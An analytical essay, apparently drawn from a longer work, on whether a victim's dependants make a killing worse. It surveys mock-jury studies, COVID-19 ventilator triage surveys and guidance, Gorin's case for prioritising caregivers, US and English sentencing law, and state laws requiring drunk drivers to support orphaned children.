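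A killer's sentence can depend on how the victim's relatives speak as well as on what they have lost. Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, showed 581 people the sentencing phase of a capital trial. Angry statements increased death sentences, and mock jurors chose death more often after angry statements than after sad ones. A sad widow has lost as much as an angry one, so if her tone affects the sentence, the sentence is a poor measure of how much her loss adds to the wrong.

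Mock jurors seem able to ignore some facts about the victim. In *Sinners and Saints*, 305 people judged a capital case in which the victim's social standing was high, low or unstated, and that standing made no difference to the sentence. This fits the view that popularity and status do not affect how wrong a murder is, although a choice between only two sentences would also hide a small effect.

In the same experiment, mock jurors gave fewer death sentences when they were shown any evidence of what executing the *defendant* would do to the people close to him. This resembles the case of the attacker with five children, because the jurors had to decide whether to have a man killed for what he had done, and his innocent relatives would suffer. They may have wanted to spare his relatives, but the evidence also improved their opinion of him, so they may have spared him for his own sake.

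None of these experiments compares a victim who has a family with one who has nobody. In the experiment by Skorinko and colleagues, the victim always had a fiancée and a father who loved him, and only the way they described their loss varied. Neither was a child who relied on him.

### Designing a direct test

An experiment on the father-of-five case would need to detect a small difference, which ratings on a seven-point scale may not do. When the average rating of a convicted murderer's culpability is already above 6, many participants have little or no room to rate another murderer higher. A better question, based on Hurka's thresholds, is how many lives each killing would have to save before it was permissible. The answers could show a difference between two killings that participants would rate equally as "extremely wrong". However, some participants would say that no number is enough,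 and their answers would not show whether the victim's children affected their judgment.

The experimenter would also have to decide whether each participant judges one killing or both. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies of sacrificial dilemmas that how the question is asked can reverse people's judgment of which of two acts is more moral. Participants who see the father and the loner side by side may notice that the experimenter is testing their belief in equality, and call the killings equal because that is the respectable answer. Participants who see only one killing face no such pressure, but they may imagine a family for the loner unless the story rules it out. A result that held under both methods would be much more convincing than one from either alone.

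If people do think the father's killing is worse, a few variations on the story could show why. The table compares each killing with the killing of a loner the gunman knows nothing about.

| The killing | If people count the children's loss | If people react to the word "father" | If people judge the killer's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father of five, and the gunman knows nothing about him | Worse | Worse | Equal |
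| An estranged father of five whose children lose nothing, and the gunman knows nothing about him | Equal | Worse | Equal |
| A loner, and the gunman wrongly believes he has five young children | Equal | Equal | Worse |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and the results would support the claim that people count the children's loss only if only the first killing seems worse. Many participants would probably have more than one of these reactions, in which case the experimenter could compare the size of the differences, for instance by checking whether killing the father raises the threshold more than killing the estranged father does.

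## Choosing whom to save: surveys and medical practice

### The Seattle committee

In 1961 the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center did not have enough dialysis machines for everyone whose kidneys had failed, and the patients it turned away died. An Admissions and Policy Committee of six laypeople and one doctor with no expertise in kidney disease chose who would be treated. According to *Prioritizing Parents* (Gorin, 2021), the committee considered how many dependants each applicant had, along with marital status, emotional stability, churchgoing, education, finances, occupation and future potential.

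The journalist Shana Alexander described the committee's secretive work in *Life* magazine in November 1962, and critics objected that the committee was judging people's virtue and social worth. In a 1968 law review article, Sanders and Dukeminier called its decisions "polluted by prejudices and mindless clichés". Gorin agrees that the members tended to favour applicants who lived the way conventional, well-off white Americans of the time were supposed to.

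The committee took dependants into account partly because taxpayers would have to support any children who became wards of the state after a parent died. Members also considered how easily a surviving spouse could remarry, and concluded that a widow with three children would find it easier than a widow with six.

This reasoning might favour a father of six over a father of three, but it treats the children as an expense. A father with ample savings could die without costing taxpayers anything, so his children would give the committee no financial reason to save him, even though they would miss him as much as poorer children would miss theirs. The critics' complaint about prejudice therefore does not apply to someone who wants to save parents for their children's sake. Gorin suspects that people who write medical guidelines rejected both ideas together, and that the committee's bad reputation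 helps explain why most guidelines ignore patients' children.

### Surveys during the pandemic

In early 2020 many hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them without enough ventilators. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues surveyed 763 people in May and June of that year for *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020). The participants came from market research panels and resembled the UK population in gender, age, income, education and employment. They imagined being an intensive care doctor with one ventilator and two patients, both of whom wanted treatment and would probably die without it. In each question the patients differed in one main respect, and participants could choose to treat either patient or toss a coin.

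In one question, one patient had three young children and the other had no dependants. Eighty per cent of participants gave the ventilator to the parent and 18 per cent tossed a coin, so at most about 2 per cent chose the patient without dependants.

The option of tossing a coin makes this result more informative than a forced choice would have been. Most participants tossed the coin when the difference between the patients seemed small or irrelevant. They did so in 65 per cent of cases when the patients were 71 and 72 years old, and in 66 per cent when one patient was white British and the other was of Black Caribbean background. So most participants seem to have thought that the three children were a real reason to save their parent.

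Participants who favoured parents may still have thought parenthood a weak reason to save someone. One participant might favour a parent only when the patients were otherwise equal, while another might save a parent with a 10 per cent chance of survival before a childless patient with an 80 per cent chance. Both would have given the same answer to this question, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how much weight people give to each factor.

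In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues came closer to measuring how much weight people give to dependants. In June 2020 they asked 525 UK residents to list five features of a patient that a doctor ought to consider in allocating a ventilator, and five that it would be wrong to consider. Unprompted, 36 per cent listed dependants as a feature to consider, and 7 per cent as one that it would be wrong to consider. Only age (81 per cent), general health (73 per cent) and the prospect of recovery (72 per cent) were listed more often as features to consider. Age had an advantage because the instructions used it as an example.

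In November and early December, another 505 people rated how much each of thirty features should count for or against giving a patient a ventilator, on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). One feature was that the patient "has several dependents", which covered young children and elderly relatives in need of care. Fifty-seven per cent of participants counted this in the patient's favour, and 41 per cent said it should make no difference.

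The table compares answers about dependants with answers about survival, age and occupation. For survival, life expectancy and age, the middle column leaves out pairs of patients who were almost the same.

| Feature of the patient | Share who treated this patient (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Average rating from −3 to +3 (Chan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Has dependants | 80% | +1.06 |
| Has a better chance of survival | 72–93% | −0.21 for a *lower* chance |
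| Would live longer after treatment | 78–83% | +1.30 |
| Is younger | 71–79% | +0.47 for being *older* |
| Is a healthcare worker | 63% | +1.44 if the worker caught COVID-19 from patients, +0.84 if the worker does not treat such patients |

When participants had to choose between two patients, they favoured one with young children about as often as one who was younger or had longer to live. A large difference in the chance of survival could persuade even more people. In the ratings, having dependants counted for more than age or a low chance of survival, but less than life expectancy.

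The average for a low chance of survival is misleading, however, because people disagreed about which way it should count. While 51 per cent counted it against the patient, 28 per cent counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they thought such a patient was worse off and so needed more help. These answers partly cancelled out in the average. This didn't happen with the ratings for dependants, because hardly anyone counted dependants against a patient.

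It is less clear why 80 per cent favoured a parent in one survey and only 57 per cent counted dependants in a patient's favour in the other. "Several dependents" is vaguer than "three young children" and may have made some people think of elderly relatives. People may also find it easier to call a feature irrelevant when they rate it in a list than when it is the only difference between two patients who both need the ventilator.

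Participants treated having dependants differently from being popular. More than 75 per cent said it should make no difference whether a patient was a celebrity, and the average rating was only +0.10. This fits an additive account that counts the people who depend on a patient but not the patient's fans.

Wilkinson and colleagues list some older consultations in which people expressed similar views. In a 2009 telephone survey of 500 Canadians about pandemic planning, adults with dependants were among the groups respondents wanted to put first. At public meetings in Central Texas, residents stressed the importance of family, and some suggested giving priority to patients whose families depended on them.

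None of these surveys shows why people favour patients with dependants. Most participants who named dependants in the open-ended survey gave no reason. They may have been thinking of what the children would lose, but they may also have admired parents, worried about taxpayers as the Seattle committee did, or thought that the parent had more to live for. Goodwin and Landy's experiments on the value of older children do not rule out this last explanation either.

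The questions also don't separate dependence from attachment, since none included a patient who, like the adored uncle, is loved but has no dependants. Neither UK survey compared a parent of five with a parent of one, so the results don't show whether the number of children matters.

### What official guidance said

British professional guidance did not go as far as the public. In April 2020 the British Medical Association advised doctors to consider a patient's chance of survival, prospect of recovery, other illnesses, frailty and wishes, and whether the patient was an essential worker, but it did not mention dependants. Chan and colleagues suggest that essential work could include looking after children or elderly relatives. But a doctor who used that argument would be saving parents because their work is useful to society, which is close to the kind of reasoning that damaged the Seattle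 committee's reputation.

Chan and colleagues contrast this with Australia where, they report, the government's health department gave priority to vulnerable groups, people with dependants and frontline medical workers if patients would benefit equally. They cite the Australian Department of Health's *Australian Health Sector Emergency Response Plan for Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), but that plan contains no such rule. Its ethical framework lists nine general values, such as equity, proportionality and trust, and it mentions a triage algorithm only as something officials might still develop.

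The rule that Chan and colleagues describe is much closer to one from the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society (ANZICS). In *ANZICS guiding principles for complex decision making during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Warrillow, Austin and colleagues (2020) tell doctors to begin with clinical priority, which depends on a patient's chance of survival, other illnesses, and probable length and quality of life afterwards. Favouring "adults with caring responsibilities" may be justifiable only if patients rank similarly on these grounds, and the same applies to favouring disadvantaged groups, younger patients and frontline health workers.

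So being a carer could break a tie at most, and even that was not certain. Warrillow and colleagues list these considerations in no order of importance, and let health organisations and local authorities decide how to handle ties in a way that reflects what the community expects. When ANZICS (2020) announced the principles in April, it added that individual jurisdictions could modify them.

The principles seem never to have been replaced, and ANZICS lists them among the COVID-19 guidelines on its website. But they apply only when a global pandemic leaves intensive care units with more patients than they can treat, so they give carers no priority at other times.

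It is also unclear whether any Australian government adopted the tie-breaker. In 2021 The Conversation, a news site where academics write about their research, reported that governments in Australia either had no coronavirus triage protocols or had not published them. A consultation report on the Australian National University's *Ethical Decision-Making Framework* recommended basing triage in Canberra primarily on patients' immediate health concerns, which would give little weight to their dependants.

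### Gorin's argument for giving parents priority

Gorin, a philosopher at Colorado State University, thinks hospitals should give some weight to whether a patient is the primary caregiver of a dependent child. If two patients are otherwise equal, or nearly so, and only one can have a life-saving treatment, he would favour the caregiver. Caregiving could serve as a tie-breaker or give the patient a better chance in a lottery. Gorin does not claim that it should outweigh prognosis.

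To avoid the Seattle committee's mistakes, he looks for a justification that does not appeal to anyone's social value, treat some people as worth more than others, or assume that raising children is a better way to live. He therefore rejects two arguments that might seem promising.

One argument for giving parents priority is that they lose more by dying, because death ends their relationship with their children and the project of bringing them up. Gorin replies that in one sense everyone loses everything by dying. Other people may care as deeply about their art, their pets or their collection of antique lawn mowers as parents do about their children. A hospital that assumed parents had more to lose would be judging what people ought to value.

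The other rejected argument is that parents must look after their children and society must protect children, so hospitals may have a duty to keep parents alive to provide that care. Gorin thinks such a duty would be too demanding. A tax break for parents does not cause anyone else's death, but giving a parent the only ventilator may. Lawyers and financial advisers also have duties to their clients, and nobody thinks hospitals must save them first for that reason.

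His own argument is based on the harm to the child:

1. Children who lose a primary caregiver are more likely to become mentally ill and to die early.
2. So, other things being equal, saving a caregiver protects more people's health than saving someone without dependants.
3. Pandemic guidelines already aim to save as many lives and protect as much health as possible, and they favour frontline health workers because those workers protect other people's health.
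4. Unless there is a relevant difference between the two groups, the guidelines should therefore give caregivers some priority as well.

Gorin finds a precedent in a 2005 US government plan for distributing scarce flu vaccine. Its highest priority group included pregnant women and people in regular contact with babies under six months. The babies were too young for the vaccine, so the only way to protect them was to vaccinate the people around them.

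A nurse can go on to save dozens of patients, while a parent protects only a few children. That is a reason to give the nurse more priority than the parent, but not a reason to give the parent none. Anyone who objects that Gorin uses the childless patient merely as a means would also have to object to favouring the nurse.

A more serious problem for Gorin's argument is that the health benefit is small. On the Nordic mortality figures, if five children lose a parent, there is about a 2 per cent chance that one of them will die within twenty years as a result. If we count only lives, saving a father of five is like saving about 1.02 people. A childless patient with a 51 per cent chance of survival would be as good a choice as the father with a 50 per cent chance. Counting mental illness would increase the father's advantage, but the argument still seems to support little more than a tie-breaker.

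Much of what the children lose, such as their father's company, is not a loss of health. If the people who favoured the parent of three were thinking of that kind of loss, they had a stronger reason than the one Gorin gives. He discusses only health because he wants to persuade people who think doctors should consider nothing else.

### Objections and replies

The main objection Gorin considers is that giving parents priority unfairly discriminates against people without children. Some people cannot have children, and others reasonably choose not to. Under his proposal, people in either group might die because they are childless.

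Gorin answers that discrimination is unjust when it relies on something irrelevant, and that the harm to a child is relevant. A doctor who saves the parent for the child's sake need not think that parents are better people. Gorin adds that people without children benefit from the policy too, because everyone was once a dependent child and had an interest in their parents' survival.

The second part of this reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose a childless woman of sixty lost her mother when she was six, at a time when no hospital gave parents priority. If a hospital now passes her over in favour of a parent, the policy disadvantages her even though it never protected her as a child. It could be unfair to her even if it is fair to people who live under it from birth. Gorin's answer to her must therefore depend mainly on the harm to the other patient's children.

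Another objection is that many adults also depend on someone, such as an ailing father whose daughter nurses him or a disabled man who relies on his sister. Gorin accepts that in principle anyone whose death would damage a dependant's health should have some priority. He would still limit the policy to caregivers of children, partly because the evidence about other dependants is weaker.

Gorin mentions research showing that people are more likely to die after losing a spouse, but argues that it does not justify giving married patients priority, because it compared widowed people with married people rather than with people who had never married. Comparing them with people who had never married seems to be the wrong test, because the effect of a spouse's death depends on how the survivor would have fared if the spouse had lived. Studies of bereaved children likewise compare them with children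 whose parents are alive. If Gorin's standard ruled out the evidence about widowed people, it would also rule out most of the evidence for his own argument.

His practical reason for the limit is more convincing. Hospitals can usually find out whether a patient is a parent, but checking whether an adult friend's health depends on the patient would be slow and intrusive. Many desperate patients would also be tempted to exaggerate.

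Even so, a record of parenthood does not prove that someone is bringing up a child. A hospital that relied on records alone might give priority to the estranged father of five and none to a grandmother who was raising her grandchildren. Gorin's argument supports giving priority to the grandmother, so the hospital would have to ask who looks after the children.

### From saving to killing

Some of the reasons for saving a person in the ventilator surveys clearly do not make killing that person more wrong. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, 84 per cent of the participants who rated features counted a long wait for a ventilator in a patient's favour. In the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, between 88 and 94 per cent chose to treat the patient who would need the ventilator for less time, because the doctor could then treat more people. But hardly anyone would say that murder is worse when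 the victim has been waiting longer for treatment, or less wrong when the victim would need a ventilator for months.

Having dependants might be another consideration that matters only when help is scarce, or it might also affect how wrong a killing is. A participant could choose the parent of three on either view, so we cannot infer from the 80 per cent figure how many people hold each view.

Taking a patient off a ventilator is somewhat closer to killing, since the doctor would be ending treatment that keeps the patient alive. Wilkinson and colleagues asked participants about doing this when patients had different chances of survival. In every case, fewer participants favoured the patient with the better chance when this meant disconnecting someone else than when both patients were still waiting. The researchers did not ask about disconnecting a patient with children.

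A future survey could ask Hurka's threshold question about two patients already on ventilators, one with five young children and one with no ties. If respondents set a higher threshold for disconnecting the parent, that would be some evidence that they think dependants strengthen the objection to ending a life. It would not settle what they think about murder, because some people regard disconnecting a patient as letting the patient die, and because the doctor would be acting to save others.

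## What courts and legislatures do

To convict the father's killer of murder, a prosecutor has to prove that he killed the man and had the state of mind the law requires. The children are not part of the offence, so the gunman who shot the loner committed the same crime, and a jury could convict both men without learning whether anyone misses either victim. The children's loss comes up later, when a court chooses the sentence and when someone claims compensation.

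Legislatures sometimes grade murders by who the victim was. *Status Disparities in the Capital of Capital Punishment* (Phillips, 2009) lists the kinds of murder that made defendants in Houston, Texas, eligible for the death penalty in the 1990s. They included killing for pay, killing during a robbery, killing several people, killing a police officer and killing a child under six. None of them concerned the victim's dependants. Leaving five children without a father would not have made a gunman eligible, although killing one of the children as well would have, because he would then have killed two people. Even the special categories are unclear evidence of a belief that some murders are worse, because a state may threaten death for killing police officers simply to deter people from shooting them.

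### Booth and Payne

In 1983 John Booth and Willie Reid robbed and murdered Irvin Bronstein, 78, and his wife Rose, 75, in their Baltimore home. Because the prosecution sought the death penalty, Maryland law required a victim impact statement. Officials interviewed the couple's son, daughter, son-in-law and granddaughter. The jury received a document describing the Bronsteins, the family's grief, and their opinions of the crimes and the defendant. The jury chose a death sentence.

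In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars victim impact statements when a jury is deciding whether to impose the death penalty. The majority reasoned that the sentence must depend on the defendant's "personal responsibility and moral guilt", and that a family's suffering may have nothing to do with either. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court rules out consideration of victim's family in capital cases*, Justice Powell warned in the majority opinion that someone could face execution merely because the victim's relatives were willing and able to express their anguish. The majority also feared that juries would punish killers more severely when the victims had been assets to their communities.

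The argument about guilt is strongest when the killer knew nothing about the family, and much weaker when a gunman shoots a father in front of his children. A narrower rule could have let juries hear about relatives the killer knew of or should have expected the victim to have, but the majority made an exception only for evidence directly related to the circumstances of the crime.

The Court reversed its position four years later, in the case of Pervis Payne. A jury had convicted Payne of stabbing to death Charisse Christopher, 28, and her two-year-old daughter, Lacie, in their flat in Millington, Tennessee. Charisse's three-year-old son, Nicholas, survived wounds that went through his body. At the sentencing hearing, his grandmother said that he cried for his mother and did not seem to understand why she never came home. The prosecutor told the jury that his mother would never kiss him good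 night again. The jury sentenced Payne to death for each murder.

In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Booth* by six votes to three. The majority held that the Constitution does not stop a state from letting the jury hear about the victim and the family's grief, although a court can still step in if the evidence is so inflammatory that it makes the trial unfair. The majority pointed out that punishment has long depended partly on how much harm an offender causes. Under the law of attempts, for example, a man who shoots at someone and misses usually gets a lighter sentence than one who hits, even if both meant to kill.

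The majority also thought that *Booth* was unfair to prosecutors, because a defendant who faces execution may introduce almost any favourable evidence about himself. Payne's girlfriend had testified that he behaved like a father to her three children, and that they loved and would miss him. Under *Booth*, the jury could hear this testimony, but not evidence about the child who missed Charisse Christopher. A defender of *Booth* could reply that the children's affection mattered only as evidence of Payne's character.

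The U.S. Supreme Court has addressed the fear that victim impact evidence would lead juries to rank victims by their worth. It said that prosecutors generally offer this evidence to show each victim's "uniqueness as an individual human being", not to encourage comparisons, such as the thought that killing a devoted parent deserves death and killing a scoundrel does not. A loner is as unique as a father, so by this reasoning a jury has no more reason to be severe with the father's killer than with the loner's.

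This answer addresses why prosecutors offer the evidence, but jurors may use it differently. The prosecutor in Payne's case also did more than show that Charisse Christopher was unique. He told the jury that the burden Nicholas would carry helped make the crime especially cruel, which is an additive argument. A prosecutor in the loner's case could not make that argument, and might not find a witness to describe the victim.

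*Payne* allows states to admit evidence about the victim's family but does not require them to. The justices did not hold that killing a parent is worse than killing someone without ties, and the facts would have been a poor test of that claim. The man who killed Nicholas's mother also stabbed Nicholas in the same room, so Nicholas suffered from much more than losing her.

English judges have less freedom, because every adult murderer receives a life sentence and the family's loss can affect only the minimum term in prison. Under the Sentencing Act 2020, which covers England and Wales, the minimum term for both gunmen in the father-of-five case would normally start at thirty years because they used firearms, and the judge would then adjust it. The Act's list of aggravating factors includes a victim's vulnerability through age or disability, and suffering that the killer inflicted before the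 death. The list does not mention dependants, but it is not exhaustive. The Act also requires judges to consider any harm that an offence caused or might foreseeably have caused. Relatives can describe their loss to the court, though judges are supposed to disregard their opinions about the right sentence. A judge may therefore give the five children some weight, but the Act does not set a number of years to add for them.

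### Who received death sentences in Houston

Experiments with mock jurors have given mixed results on whether a family's grief affects the sentence. Phillips studied the real cases of 504 adults indicted for capital murder between 1992 and 1999 in Harris County, which includes Houston. The district attorney sought the death penalty against 129 of them, and 98 were sentenced to death.

The study was about the victim's social status and did not directly measure whether victims had children. Phillips measured how integrated a victim was in the community by whether they were married or widowed. The other measures were the median income of the victim's neighbourhood, whether the victim had a college degree or a criminal record, and whether the victim was white or Hispanic, as most people in the county were.

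Phillips then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding constant other features of the case, such as the defendant's criminal record, the method of killing and the type of murder. To allow for how gruesome the murders were, a research assistant recorded details such as torture or a victim's pleas for life from more than 3,400 newspaper articles. Missing information reduced the number of cases to 446. The table gives the estimated chances for otherwise average cases, first with the victim characteristic and then without it.

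| Characteristic of the victim | District attorney sought death | Jury imposed death, once the district attorney sought it | Death sentence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married or widowed | 24% vs 16% | 67% vs 75% | 16% vs 12% |
| College degree | 24% vs 18% | 92% vs 67% | 22% vs 12% |
| White or Hispanic | 22% vs 14% | 77% vs 64% | 17% vs 9% |
| No criminal record | 20% vs 12% | 70% vs 75% | 14% vs 9% |

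Killing someone who was married or widowed raised the chance of a death sentence from 12 to 16 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant by conventional standards, although Phillips argues that significance tests are unnecessary when the data cover every case instead of a sample. All of the increase came from the district attorney's decisions about when to seek death. Once he had sought it, juries were slightly less likely to agree if the victim had been married or widowed. Phillips suspects that the district attorney sometimes overreached on behalf of such victims and that jurors partly corrected him. If jurors had thought that bereaving a family made a murder much worse, we might have expected them to agree more often in these cases, but they saw only the cases that he had selected.

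Marital status is also a poor measure of whether someone has dependants. It counts a widower with no living family or friends as integrated, but not an unmarried mother of five. Phillips cites a local survey in which married people were more likely to have children, so the measure is loosely related to dependence.

The largest differences in the study have little to do with family. The chance of a death sentence nearly doubled when the victim had a college degree. Phillips found that the chance was 30 per cent when the victim had all four characteristics in the table and 5 per cent when the victim had none. Marriage accounts for only part of that gap. Neighbourhood income made no difference after adjustment. Phillips also describes research in Nebraska by David Baldus and colleagues, who found that each step up in the prestige of the victim's occupation raised the chance of a death sentence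 about as much as an additional aggravating circumstance listed in the state's law.

Phillips considers several possible explanations for the pattern. A victim's relatives and friends may press the police to build a stronger case, demand that the district attorney seek death, and keep journalists interested. A loner has nobody to do this, so having a family could affect the sentence even if no official thought the father's murder was worse. This pressure might improve the evidence, whose strength Phillips could not measure. Prosecutors and jurors may also sympathise more with victims who resemble them, or see the death of a high-status person as more tragic. They could have either reaction without judging the killing itself more wrong.

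These figures are therefore better evidence of prejudice and outside pressure than of considered moral belief. If they were a guide to how wrong each killing was, whether the victim had a degree would matter more than whether the victim was married.

### Paying the family

The definition of murder does not take the victim's relatives into account, but compensation for a death depends on what they have lost. English courts long refused to award it, so a careless coachman could owe more for maiming a passenger than for killing one. In 1808 a man named Baker sued over a stagecoach accident that had injured his wife, who died about a month later. The judge allowed him damages for losing her company during that month but not after her death, because a civil court could not treat a death as an injury.

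The Fatal Accidents Act 1846 gave a victim's spouse, parents and children the right to sue for their own losses. In 1852 the courts limited these claims to financial losses, which ruled out grief. Parliament added a fixed payment for bereavement in 1982, but only for spouses and for parents who had lost a child under eighteen. The father's five children could therefore claim for lost support but not for grief. Someone who carelessly kills the father may owe his family a large sum, while an equally careless person who kills the loner may owe little more than the cost of a funeral.

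This implies only that nobody can compensate the loner for losing his life, not that his life was worth less. The criminal law protects him as fully as it protects the father, though he would have very little protection if civil damages were the only penalty for killing.

The 1846 Act also let relatives sue only if the victim could have sued had he lived. So if a woman lawfully shot an attacker who had five children, the children would have no claim against her, which is also what Cornell's view implies.

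### Drunk drivers who kill parents

Some American states now order payments to a victim's children as part of a criminal sentence, which ordinary restitution law did not always allow. In *State v. Fontaine*, as summarised by VictimLaw, a drunk driver had killed someone with two young children. The trial judge ordered the driver to contribute to their support, but the appeal court held that the restitution statutes did not authorise this.

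In 2022, Tennessee passed the first law designed for these cases, *Ethan's, Hailey's, and Bentley's Law*. When a drunk driver kills the parent of a minor, the sentencing judge must order the driver to pay maintenance until the child is eighteen and has left high school. The amount depends on the child's needs, resources, previous standard of living and emotional condition, among other things.

*State of Tennessee v. James Lee Dennis* (2026), decided by the Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals, was the first appeal about how to apply the law. In August 2023, Dennis drove more than six miles the wrong way along a motorway and hit a car driven by Shawn Stewart, who died at the scene. Stewart had two children under ten and had earned almost three quarters of the household's income. The trial judge ordered Dennis to pay $500 a month for the older child and $400 a month for the younger, a total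 of $113,700. The judge took into account the family's life insurance, social security payments and the civil settlement Stewart's widow had already received. The appeal court upheld the order in March 2026.

The judge set the prison term separately, giving Dennis ten years from a range of eight to twelve. To justify going above the minimum, the judge cited an earlier assault, the severity of Stewart's injuries and the great risk to human life. The appeal court said that the injuries should not have counted, since vehicular homicide already involves a death, but it upheld the sentence. The children determined how much Dennis owed, but none of the judge's stated reasons for the prison term concerned them.

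The law also distinguishes dependence from attachment. Stewart also had two adult children, who wrote to the judge before the sentencing but were too old to receive maintenance. The younger children's sadness was relevant only because the judge had to consider their emotional condition when deciding what they needed. The Kentucky General Assembly's version covers any "child or dependent", and the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to restitution payments for the support of a child* includes children who have lost a guardian. Under a law like the Texas one, grandchildren could be entitled to support after the death of a grandmother who was raising them.

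The family may also wait years for the money a court orders Dennis to pay. If he cannot pay from prison, he has up to a year after his release to begin. If he serves all ten years, the older child will have left school by then. He will still owe the money, but it will come too late to help raise that child.

According to Tal (2026), in *New Missouri law requires drunk drivers to pay child support*, Missouri became the eighth state with such a law in July 2026. *Support Bentley's Law*, a page from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), lists the other seven as Tennessee, Kentucky, Texas, Maine, South Dakota, Utah and Montana.

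Supporters often defend these laws as a deterrent. Dave Griffith, who sponsored the Missouri bill, told Tal he hoped people who knew the consequences would think twice before driving drunk. The deterrent is probably weak, because a driver who has ignored the risk of prison and of his own death is unlikely to be put off by monthly payments he will owe only if he kills a parent. MADD also says the laws serve justice and give families another way to get restitution. That is a better reason for making the driver's debt depend on whether his victim had children.

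Cost may explain some of the limits. One question in MADD's *Bentley's Law Q and A* (2023) is about the extra hearings and expert witnesses that courts might need to set the payments. A legislature might leave out adult children and friends to limit these costs, without thinking their losses are unimportant.

The Tennessee law covers drunk drivers but not murderers. If the gunman shot the father of five in Tennessee, the law would not require him to pay the children, though they could sue him. This limit probably reflects the history of the campaign rather than a belief among legislators that orphaning children by drunk driving is worse than orphaning them by murder. In 2021 a drunk driver killed Cecilia Williams's son, her daughter-in-law and one of her grandsons, and she asked the Missouri legislature for a law to help children in the same position as those who survived.
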